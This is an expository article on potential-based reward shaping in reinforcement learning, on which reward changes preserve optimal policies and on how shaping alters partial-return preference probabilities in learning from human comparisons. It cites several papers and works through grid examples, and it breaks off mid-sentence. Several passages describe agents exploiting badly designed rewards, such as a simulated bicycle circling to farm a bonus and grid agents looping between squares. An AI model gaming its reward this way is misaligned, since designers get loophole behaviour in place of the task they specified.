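# Reward changes that preserve optimal policies and reward changes that preserve trajectory preferences

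## Rewards, policies and comparisons of trajectory segments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The same behaviour can be best under many different reward functions. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it when the agent leaves them.

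Reward changes that leave behaviour the same don't matter to an engineer who writes the reward function by hand and only wants a well-behaved agent. They do matter to someone inferring a reward function from evidence about what a person values. Watching the person act cannot distinguish two reward functions under which the person would act identically. Asking the person to compare two short trajectory segments sometimes can, because a segment may end after a bonus has been added but before it has been subtracted again.

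Working backwards is useful in practice because success is hard to define and measure in many applications, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An agent with a badly specified reward may also find loopholes that score well but accomplish nothing. In reward learning, an algorithm fits the reward to data instead of a person writing it by hand. The data may be expert demonstrations, in which case the task is called inverse reinforcement learning, or a person's comparisons between pieces of behaviour.

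### Markov decision processes

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write as (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions. The transition distribution τ(s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. A transition (s, a, s′) is one step from state s to next state s′ by action a, and the reward function R assigns it the number R(s, a, s′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Some tasks also have terminal states, which the agent never leaves and where it receives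 no further reward.

A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π is a rule for acting, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the return it can expect from a given state:

Vπ(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s and follows π]

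Its Q-function is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action, good or bad, and follows the policy from then on:

Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)]

The expectation here runs over the next states s′ that τ(s, a) allows. An optimal policy π⋆ is one that no other policy beats from any state, so that Vπ⋆(s) ≥ Vπ(s) for every s and every π. A task can have several optimal policies, but they all share one value function, V⋆, and one Q-function, Q⋆. The difference between these two is the optimal advantage:

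A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

The optimal advantage of an action is its expected return minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

A corridor with two squares and an exit illustrates all of these. The agent can move left or right, and the exit is to the right of square 2. Moving left from square 1 leaves the agent where it is. Every step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. The optimal policy is to go right. This takes one step from square 2, so V⋆(2) = −1, and two steps from square 1, so V⋆(1) = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Going left from square 2 puts the agent in square 1, so Q⋆(2, left) = −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. The optimal advantage of this move is −2.71 − (−1) = −1.71.

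People who infer reward from behaviour usually allow for mistakes by the expert, and they commonly assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The Boltzmann-rational policy formalises this by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βA⋆(s, a)), where β > 0 is the inverse temperature. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert in square 2 goes right about 85 per cent of the time.

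### Fitting reward to comparisons

Kaufmann and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues with independently introducing reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. It has been widely adopted since 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. A few years later, researchers began applying it to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method for language models in three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, fitting a reward model to human preference data, and optimising the first model against the second.

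In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues showed a person two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The person could also call them equally good or decline to compare them, and pairs the person declined to compare were excluded from the dataset. A contractor took three to five seconds on a typical pair, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Each clip showed a segment, which is a finite run of consecutive states and actions from a trajectory. The two clips generally began in different states, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the agent to a state of their choosing.

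To get from choices to rewards, one needs an assumption about how the choices come about. The usual one is that people respond to the partial return of each segment, meaning the sum of the rewards inside it. For a segment σ with n transitions,

G(σ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Christiano and colleagues left the discount out, which amounts to assuming that a person does not care when things happen within a clip; they regarded a discounted sum as equally reasonable. The probability that a person prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ is then

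P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(βG(σ₁)) / [exp(βG(σ₁)) + exp(βG(σ₂))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(βG(σ₁)) turns this into the logistic function of the difference between the two sums:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)]))

This is the partial-return model. It takes a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons and applies it to trajectory segments. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. In the partial-return model, the log-odds of preferring σ₁, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal β times the difference in partial return.

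The inverse temperature β sets how sharply choices respond to that difference. If σ₁ is worth one unit more than σ₂, the person picks σ₁ about 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, about 73 per cent at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent at β = 5. In the limit of infinite β, the person always picks the better segment, so the comparisons are noiseless. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the probabilities in the same way as multiplying β by ten, so choices alone cannot distinguish a change in reward scale from a change in β. For this reason, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly sets β to 1 and lets the reward scale determine how sharply choices respond.

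The fitting itself is ordinary supervised learning. Each comparison enters the dataset as a triple (σ₁, σ₂, μ). The label μ is the pair (1, 0) if the person chose σ₁, (0, 1) if the person chose σ₂, and (½, ½) for a tie. The algorithm starts from some candidate reward function, computes the probability P that the partial-return model assigns to each choice, and adjusts the candidate to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

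loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ ln P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

The sum runs over all comparisons in the dataset. A choice adds a lot to the loss if it had a low probability under the candidate reward function, and almost nothing if its probability was close to 1. If 100 people see the same pair and 73 choose σ₁, the loss on that pair is lowest when P is 0.73, which at β = 1 means a difference in partial return of about 0.99. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible reward function therefore reproduces the choice frequencies, and so also the differences in partial return. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the fitted function as the reward to look for a good policy, either after the fitting or in parallel with it, as in the 2017 paper.

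Real labellers do not follow the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors however large the difference in reward is. Their method still assumed that preferences depend on the sum of rewards over a segment, and Knox and colleagues found the same assumption in nearly all the influential later work, including OpenAI's 2022 language models. Knox and colleagues proposed a regret model instead, in which people judge how good the decisions in a segment were.

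### Potential shaping

Potential shaping predates all of this and had a different purpose. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers add rewards along the way. These can lead to unwanted behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an example from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on every lap.

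Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of extra reward that rules this out. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero at terminal states. Then replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back, so without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state earns no extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the new reward function has the same optimal policies as the old one for any potential. The designer can therefore choose Φ solely to speed up learning. A rough guess at V⋆ is a good choice because it lets the agent learn early on which states are promising. In one of their tests, on a grid, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random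 direction otherwise, and each step gives a reward of −1. From most squares, a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Shaping is safe because every choice of Φ yields a reward function with the same optimal policies. But there are infinitely many choices, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward function.

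### What data can identify

Economists met this difficulty before computer scientists did, in work on dynamic discrete choice, which estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as recovering, from behaviour, the reward function, discount factor and beliefs about the effects of actions that together determine that behaviour. This is impossible without further restrictions. Under the usual model of noisy choice, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, so even a perfect record of behaviour fixes only those differences.

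Skalse and colleagues model every data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would generate in unlimited quantity. For demonstrations, f(R) might be the Boltzmann-rational policy under R. For comparisons, it is the full list of choice probabilities. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the best any learning algorithm can do with data from that source is find the group that contains the true reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the reward functions that remain possible given the feedback the "feasible set".

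We can conveniently describe the groups by the changes that turn one member into another. A change of reward that leaves the data unchanged is an invariance of the source. The source identifies reward up to a set of changes if those changes turn each reward function into every other member of its group, and into nothing outside it.

Sources differ in how finely they sort reward functions. For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which ends the episode, with reward x for the left one and y for the right. Someone who knows only which buttons are optimal can sort the pairs (x, y) into three groups: x > y, x < y, and x = y. Someone who knows β and the exact probability of preferring the left press to the right one can calculate x − y, and so can sort the pairs into one group for each value of x − y. Each of these narrower groups lies inside one of the three. In general, a source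 f is finer than a source g if g groups together any two reward functions that f does, and also groups together some that f separates. If one can compute the data of g from the data of f, then f sorts at least as finely as g.

For some pairs of sources, neither refines the other. For example, x − y cannot be determined from x alone, or x from x − y alone. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves by itself. In this example, the combination gives x and y exactly.

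Anything computed from a reward function, such as its set of optimal policies, also sorts reward functions into groups that give the same result. Ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy if each group that the data produce lies inside a single group of reward functions with the same optimal policies. Any reward function that fits the data will then yield an optimal policy, even if it is not the person's actual reward function.

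*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a state-dependent potential when the expert's noisy choices follow a known rule and the task's transition probabilities and discount factor are known. Segment comparisons can sometimes distinguish reward functions that differ only by such a potential. In the corridor, a step from square 1 to square 2 and a step from square 2 to square 1 both earn −1, so the partial-return model gives each an even chance of being preferred. Adding a potential of 1 on square 2 and 0 elsewhere changes the reward for the step right to −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 and the reward for the step left to −1 − 1 = −2. The Boltzmann-rational expert in square 2 still goes right 85 per cent of the time, but at β = 1 the probability of preferring the step right rises from 50 to 87 per cent.

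## What potential shaping does to policies and to segment sums

The corridor example is one case of a general rule. Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best there. It also changes a segment's partial return by an amount that depends on where the segment starts and ends, so two segments that start or end in different places can gain or lose different amounts.

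### Why optimal policies stay the same

The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In a finite task with γ < 1, Q⋆ is the only function that satisfies this equation, and the proof by Ng and colleagues relies on that. It starts by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides:

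Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′)]

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because it is the same for every action a′:

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q⋆(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms inside the expectation are now the shaped reward R′(s, a, s′). Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

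Q̂(s, a) = E[R′(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-function under that reward. Shaping has lowered the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s). The best action has lost Φ(s) like all the others, so V⋆(s) has also fallen by Φ(s), and the optimal advantage is the same as before:

[Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V⋆(s) − Φ(s)] = A⋆(s, a)

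An action is optimal if its advantage is zero, so the optimal actions are the same too. The Boltzmann-rational policy also doesn't change, because it depends only on advantages.

Shaping lowers both Vπ(s) and Qπ(s, a) by the same Φ(s) for any policy, optimal or not. As Ng and colleagues remarked, it therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return from some state still falls 0.5 short after shaping. Skalse and colleagues note that every policy's expected return, averaged over the possible starting states, drops by the same number, E[Φ(s₀)]. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return.

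For example, a task might have three states, A, B and the terminal state G. Moving from A to B, from B to G, or from B back to A gives a reward of −1, and staying in A gives −2. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The best policy goes from A to B to G, so V⋆(B) = −1 and V⋆(A) = −2.

Now let Φ(B) = 3 and let the potential be zero elsewhere. The shaped rewards are:

- A→B: −1 + 3 − 0 = 2
- B→G: −1 + 0 − 3 = −4
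- B→A: −1 + 0 − 3 = −4
- A→A: −2 + 0 − 0 = −2

The value of B falls by 3 to −4, and the value of A is still 2 − 4 = −2. Going back from B to A was worth −1 − 2 = −3 before shaping and is worth −4 − 2 = −6 after it. Both before and after shaping, going back is 2 worse than going to G, and staying in A for one step is 2 worse than moving on.

An offset of Φ(s) also appears while an agent is still learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora about Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates it after each step. Suppose one agent receives shaped rewards and starts with a table of zeros, while another receives the original rewards and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. After the same experience, their entries for s still differ by Φ(s). If both agents always pick the action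 with the highest entry, they behave identically.

### Which added rewards are safe

The 1999 theorem also has a converse. It concerns any extra reward F(s, a, s′) that a designer might add to R, and F counts as potential-based if it equals the shaping term for some Φ. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the theorem in full. For any given set of states, set of actions and discount factor, it has two halves:

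- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, then every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, whatever the transition probabilities and whatever R is.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, then there are transition probabilities and a reward function R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The first half also holds in the other direction, so the two sets of optimal policies are the same. For tasks without discounting, Ng and colleagues also required that there be a terminal state with zero potential, and that every policy eventually reach it from every state. The three-state task breaks the second condition, because an agent can stay in A forever. Shaping still preserves the optimal policies there, because it adds nothing to the total reward of a loop when γ = 1. Every loop in this task loses reward, so an agent that never reaches the terminal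 state gets a total reward of negative infinity under both reward functions.

The necessity half means that every other kind of bonus spoils at least one task, though not necessarily every task. Suppose a designer adds 3 to the reward for moving from A to B but takes nothing away when the agent leaves B. A round trip A→B→A now earns 2 − 1 = 1 instead of losing 2, so the agent does better by going round forever than by leaving. With a bonus of only 1, the round trip would still lose 1 and leaving would still be optimal. But the smaller bonus would also fail if the original rewards for A→B and B→A had been −0.4 each, since the round trip would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A designer who knows the task can check whether a given bonus is harmless, but one who doesn't know the transition probabilities or the original rewards can rely only on potential-based terms. According to Bahrpeyma, no other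 form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to find a goal in MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid worlds. In one condition, the agent received a bonus for each step towards the goal but no penalty for steps away from it. It could then collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this kind of bonus learned the task.

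The argument for necessity is roughly that if F is not potential-based, there are two paths from the same state along which F adds up to different totals. One can then choose transition probabilities that let the agent pick between these paths, and an R that gives slightly more reward to the path with the lower F total. If the difference in R is smaller than the difference in F, adding F reverses the agent's choice.

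This argument requires enough freedom to choose the transition probabilities. The 1999 proof assumes the designer knows nothing about them, so any action might lead from any state to any other. A designer usually knows more. In a grid world, for example, the designer may not know where the walls are but knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, asked whether such knowledge makes other bonuses safe. They represented the knowledge as a list of transitions that might be possible, and counted a term as safe only if it preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and all transition probabilities consistent with the list. In the discounted, infinite-horizon setting, potential shaping is still the only safe additive term if the list has what they call distinguishing actions: whenever the agent might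 go from s to either of two states, the list allows a different action to lead to each. The agent could then control which state it reaches, as the argument requires.

Designers who accept other restrictions can change rewards in ways the theorem doesn't cover. Ng and colleagues noted that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is always safe, but this isn't the addition of a fixed term. A method that Forbes and colleagues published in 2024 works for tasks with episodes. According to Bahrpeyma, it allows any bonus as long as later corrections subtract the full amount by the end of the episode. The theorem doesn't cover these corrections because they depend on what happened earlier in the episode and so are not a function of a single transition.

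### How the partial return of a segment changes

The proof about optimal policies compares actions by everything that follows them. A segment stops after a few steps. For a segment with three transitions, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. Sums that collapse like this are called telescoping. For a segment σ with n transitions, the partial return under the shaped reward is

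G′(σ) = G(σ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The states between the first and last do not affect the total shaping reward. If the segment is infinite and γ < 1, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the shift in the value function. A finite segment keeps the term for its last state, which depends on what the agent did.

Let σ₁ run from s₀ to sₙ in n steps, and let σ₂ run from u₀ to uₘ in m steps. Under the partial-return model, shaping then changes the log-odds of preferring σ₁ by

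β{[γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)] − [γᵐΦ(uₘ) − Φ(u₀)]}

In the three-state task, the steps A→B and B→G both have an original reward of −1, so each has an even chance of being preferred under the model at β = 1. Shaping with Φ(B) = 3 adds 3 to the reward for A→B, because that step ends in B, and subtracts 3 from the reward for B→G, because that step starts there. The log-odds of preferring A→B rise from 0 to 6, and the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.998, even though both steps are optimal before and after shaping.

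The segments A→B→A and A→A→A have original partial returns of −2 and −4, so the model assigns probability 0.88 to the first being preferred. The shaped partial returns are 2 − 4 = −2 and −2 − 2 = −4, so the probability is unchanged. Both segments start and end in A, so the endpoint terms cancel.

Other values of Φ(B) give other probabilities, although going from A to B and then to G is optimal in every column below.

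| | Φ(B) = −3 | Φ(B) = 0 | Φ(B) = 1 | Φ(B) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A→B | −4 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward for B→G | 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Probability of preferring A→B to B→G | 0.2% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Probability of preferring A→B to A→A | 12% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Probability of preferring A→B→A to A→A→A | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Shaping can even reverse a preference between a good action and a bad one. With Φ(B) = −3, the model predicts that a person will prefer staying in A to moving to B 88 per cent of the time, although moving to B is the better decision. The reward for progress arrives only on the next step, from B to G, which a one-step segment from A does not include.

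A designer could also choose Φ = V⋆. The expected shaped reward for each action is then its optimal advantage, since E[R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s). In the three-state task, Φ(A) = −2 and Φ(B) = −1, so the steps A→B and B→G now have a reward of 0, and the steps B→A and A→A have a reward of −2. Under the original rewards, as in the corridor, the partial-return model gives a probability of 0.5 that the step towards the exit, A→B, is preferred to the step away from it, B→A. Under the shaped rewards, this probability is 0.88. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, by Knox, Stone and colleagues, illustrates the same contrast on a grid, with two segments that each include two rewards of −1 but end at different distances from the goal. Their original partial returns are equal, although their final states differ in value.

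### When the shift cancels

If two segments have the same endpoint term for every choice of Φ, then no potential shaping can change the preference between them. With γ < 1, this happens in two cases:

- The segments have the same length, start in the same state and end in the same state.
- Both are complete trajectories from the same start state, meaning that each goes on forever or ends in a terminal state with zero potential.

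Jenner and colleagues call a reward function finitely conservative if it gives equal totals to any two finite paths that meet the conditions in the first case. The name comes from physics, where the work done against a conservative force such as gravity depends only on where a path starts and ends. The lengths have to match because discounting multiplies Φ(sₙ) by γⁿ, so the same final state adds a different amount to the total when it is reached at a different time.

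Without discounting (γ = 1), a segment's length does not affect its shift. Any two segments with the same start and end states receive the same shift, and a segment that returns to its start receives none. Shaping therefore does not change the comparison between A→B→A and B→A→B, even though they start in different states. With γ < 1, shaping changes the sum of an L-step loop from s₀ by (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is generally not zero.

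The short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people in 2017 usually fit neither case, because the two clips in a pair generally started in different states. Shaping would therefore change the probabilities that a partial-return model assigns to choices between them, except for the occasional pair whose endpoint terms happen to match.

There is a further complication if the partial return is undiscounted but the agent's own objective is discounted. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then still contains γ, but the sum over the segment doesn't, so the terms in the middle no longer cancel completely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the undiscounted total over T steps:

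Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)]

Two segments of equal length with the same endpoints can now receive different shifts. Suppose the three-state task is shaped with γ = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 3, and a person compares A→B→A with A→A→A by their undiscounted totals. Shaping adds 2.7 and then −3 to the first segment, lowering its total by 0.3, and adds nothing to the second. At β = 1, the probability that the person prefers the first segment falls from 88 to 85 per cent.

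The effect grows with the length of the segment. In the experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, γ was 0.99 and an episode could last 324 steps. One of their potentials was minus the shortest-path distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. An agent that stands still at the start receives 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 on every step, or 3.24 over a full episode. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives about 1.1 in shaping rewards and 0.94 for the goal. A person who judged whole episodes by the undiscounted sum of these shaped rewards would favour the idle episode. With discounting, the successful episode is worth more than the idle one, which is worth about 0.96.

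### Comparisons between different starting points

Complete trajectories avoid the problem of the final state, but their returns still include the term −Φ(s₀). In the three-state task, a run from B to G has a return of −1 and a run from A to G has a return of −2. At β = 1, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the run from B is preferred. With Φ(B) = 3, the returns become −4 and −2, and the probability falls to 0.12, even though the agent did equally well in each run as before.

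Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved the general result as a step towards a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's rankings. They rank probability distributions over trajectories by expected return. These distributions cover chance events in the environment as well as different policies. One of their examples is a car that has a 90 per cent chance of driving safely and a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In the infinite-horizon setting, every potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two trajectory distributions if and only if their starting-state distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, are equal.

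Shaping subtracts E[Φ(s₀)] from the expected return of each distribution, with s₀ drawn from μ₁ for the first and from μ₂ for the second. If the start-state distributions are the same (μ₁ = μ₂), shaping subtracts the same number from both expected returns.

If the start-state distributions differ, some state s is more likely to be the start state under one distribution than under the other. A potential Φ that equals c at s and zero everywhere else can then reverse the ranking. If s has probability 0.6 under μ₁ and 0.4 under μ₂, the first expected return drops by 0.6c and the second by 0.4c. The gap between them shifts by 0.2c, so a large enough c pushes the first distribution below the second, however far ahead it was. If the first distribution starts out behind, a large negative c pushes it above the second.

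The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all potentials, but a particular potential may still be harmless. Skalse and colleagues define k-initial potential shaping as shaping with a potential that equals k at every possible start state. The return of every complete trajectory then changes by −k.

The effect of potential shaping also depends on whether people compare distributions or single runs. Suppose two policies each start in A half the time and in B half the time. Any potential shaping shifts their average returns by the same amount. But a labeller who sees one run of each may see one that starts in A and one that starts in B, and shaping can change the preference between those two runs.

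### Terminal states

For episodic tasks, all of these results require the potential to be zero at terminal states. If an episode ends after T steps, shaping changes its return by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ(s_T) is not zero, this change depends on where and when the agent finishes. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with pointing out that optimal policies can change as a result, and with proposing zero terminal potential as the remedy.

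Suppose the three-state task has a second exit, H, which the agent can reach from B for a reward of −2. Without shaping, going to G is better by 1. If Φ(G) = 0 but Φ(H) = 5, the step to H gains 5 that no later step cancels, so H becomes the better exit.

With discounting, shaping can change the optimal policy even if there is only one exit. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(G) = −20, going from B to G yields −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, while moving between A and B forever yields −10, so the agent now does best by never leaving. (Both figures omit −Φ(B), which is the same for each.)

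The discrepancy arises because rewards stop once the agent reaches a terminal state G. If shaping rewards continued there, each step would add γΦ(G) − Φ(G), and the discounted sum of these amounts over infinitely many steps would exactly cancel the discrepancy. When γ < 1, these missing rewards are zero only if Φ(G) = 0.

When an episode stops at a time limit, its last state isn't terminal and can have any potential, so the discounted potential of that state remains in the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that this leftover term is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential in their tasks, because 0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04. But with the same discount factor, a 20-step segment keeps about 82 per cent of its last state's potential.

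Zero terminal potential limits how much shaping helps learning. If the original reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, all episodes from the same start that end without reaching the goal have the same shaped return, however close the agent came. For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* proposes a version that allows non-zero terminal potentials, which has a stronger effect on learning speed but loses the guarantee.

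Potential shaping can also make a fatal step look attractive. One task that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used has a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials were zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava raised the potential and earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the potential based on straight-line distance gave a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping. Falling into the lava is still never optimal, because the shaping rewards of that episode add up to the same total as those of an episode that reaches the goal.

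A one-step comparison has the same flaw. Both steps earn zero reward under the original reward function, so the partial-return model gives each an even chance of being preferred. Under the shaped reward function, with β = 1, the model gives a 59 per cent chance that a person prefers the step into the lava.

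## What exact choice probabilities reveal about reward

Potential shaping changes the probabilities that the partial-return model assigns to choices between segments, so those probabilities must contain information about the potential. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much a learner can infer about reward from policies and comparisons when the data are unlimited. Their theorems apply to tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the learner knows the task and β, and that the data come from the model the learner uses.

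### What behaviour leaves open

A Boltzmann-rational policy identifies reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The second of these moves reward between the possible next states of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same. The proof first recovers the optimal advantages from the policy. A best action a⋆ has an advantage of zero, so the advantage of any other action in the same state follows from the ratio of the two probabilities:

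A⋆(s, a) = (1/β) ln[π(a | s) / π(a⋆ | s)]

In the corridor, for example, the expert in square 2 goes left 15.3 per cent of the time and right 84.7 per cent. With β = 1, the advantage of going left is therefore ln(0.153/0.847) = −1.71.

Now suppose that two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, have the same optimal advantages. Let Φ(s) = V₁⋆(s) − V₂⋆(s), which is zero at terminal states, and shape R₁ with this potential. Shaping lowers each Q-value in s by Φ(s), so the new Q-values are

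Q₁⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = A⋆(s, a) + V₁⋆(s) − [V₁⋆(s) − V₂⋆(s)] = A⋆(s, a) + V₂⋆(s) = Q₂⋆(s, a)

The shaped version of R₁ therefore has the same Q-function as R₂. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the expected reward of each action in terms of the Q-function and the value function, which is its maximum:

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q⋆(s, a) − γE[V⋆(s′)]

So the shaped version of R₁ has the same expected reward as R₂ for every action. The two can differ only in how they divide that reward among the next states, which is an S′-redistribution.

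Illustrating this in the three-state task requires an extra action, because all the existing moves are deterministic. Suppose the agent can also jump from B, landing in G or A with equal probability, for a reward of −1 either way. Changing the reward to 1 for landing in G and −3 for landing in A keeps the average at −1, so the expected return of every policy stays the same, and so does the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert.

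Another common model of an expert is the maximum-causal-entropy policy, which maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that this policy's choice probabilities determine the reward up to the same two kinds of change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a version of this result to continuous states and actions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, so there is nothing to redistribute between next states. The expert's policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping, with a potential that may differ at each step, except on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

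Stronger assumptions about the form of the reward can also remove the potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that if the reward depends only on the current state, noisy behaviour identifies it up to a constant, provided that Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] depends on the chosen action for every non-constant potential Φ. The moves of the three-state task satisfy this condition. The agent can go from A to A or B, and from B to A or G, so the expression is independent of the action only if Φ is the same in all three states. But the task's actual reward does not depend only on the current state, because moving on from A gives a reward of −1 and staying there gives −2.

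An expert who makes no mistakes provides less information. Skalse and colleagues call a change from R to R′ optimality-preserving if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state and action,

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. The function Ψ is then the optimal value function under R′. An optimal policy leaves all such changes open, including potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. This result assumes that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without that assumption, even a reward of zero everywhere would be consistent with any policy.

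In the three-state task, the reward for staying in A could be −2 or −200 without changing the optimal policy. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 would stay in A 12 per cent of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. The expert's mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much reward they lose.

### Comparing a segment with nothing

For comparisons, Skalse and colleagues considered a person who compares all possible segments of every finite length, including length zero. An empty segment consists of a single state and contains no transitions, so its partial return is zero. The probability of preferring a single transition to an empty segment is

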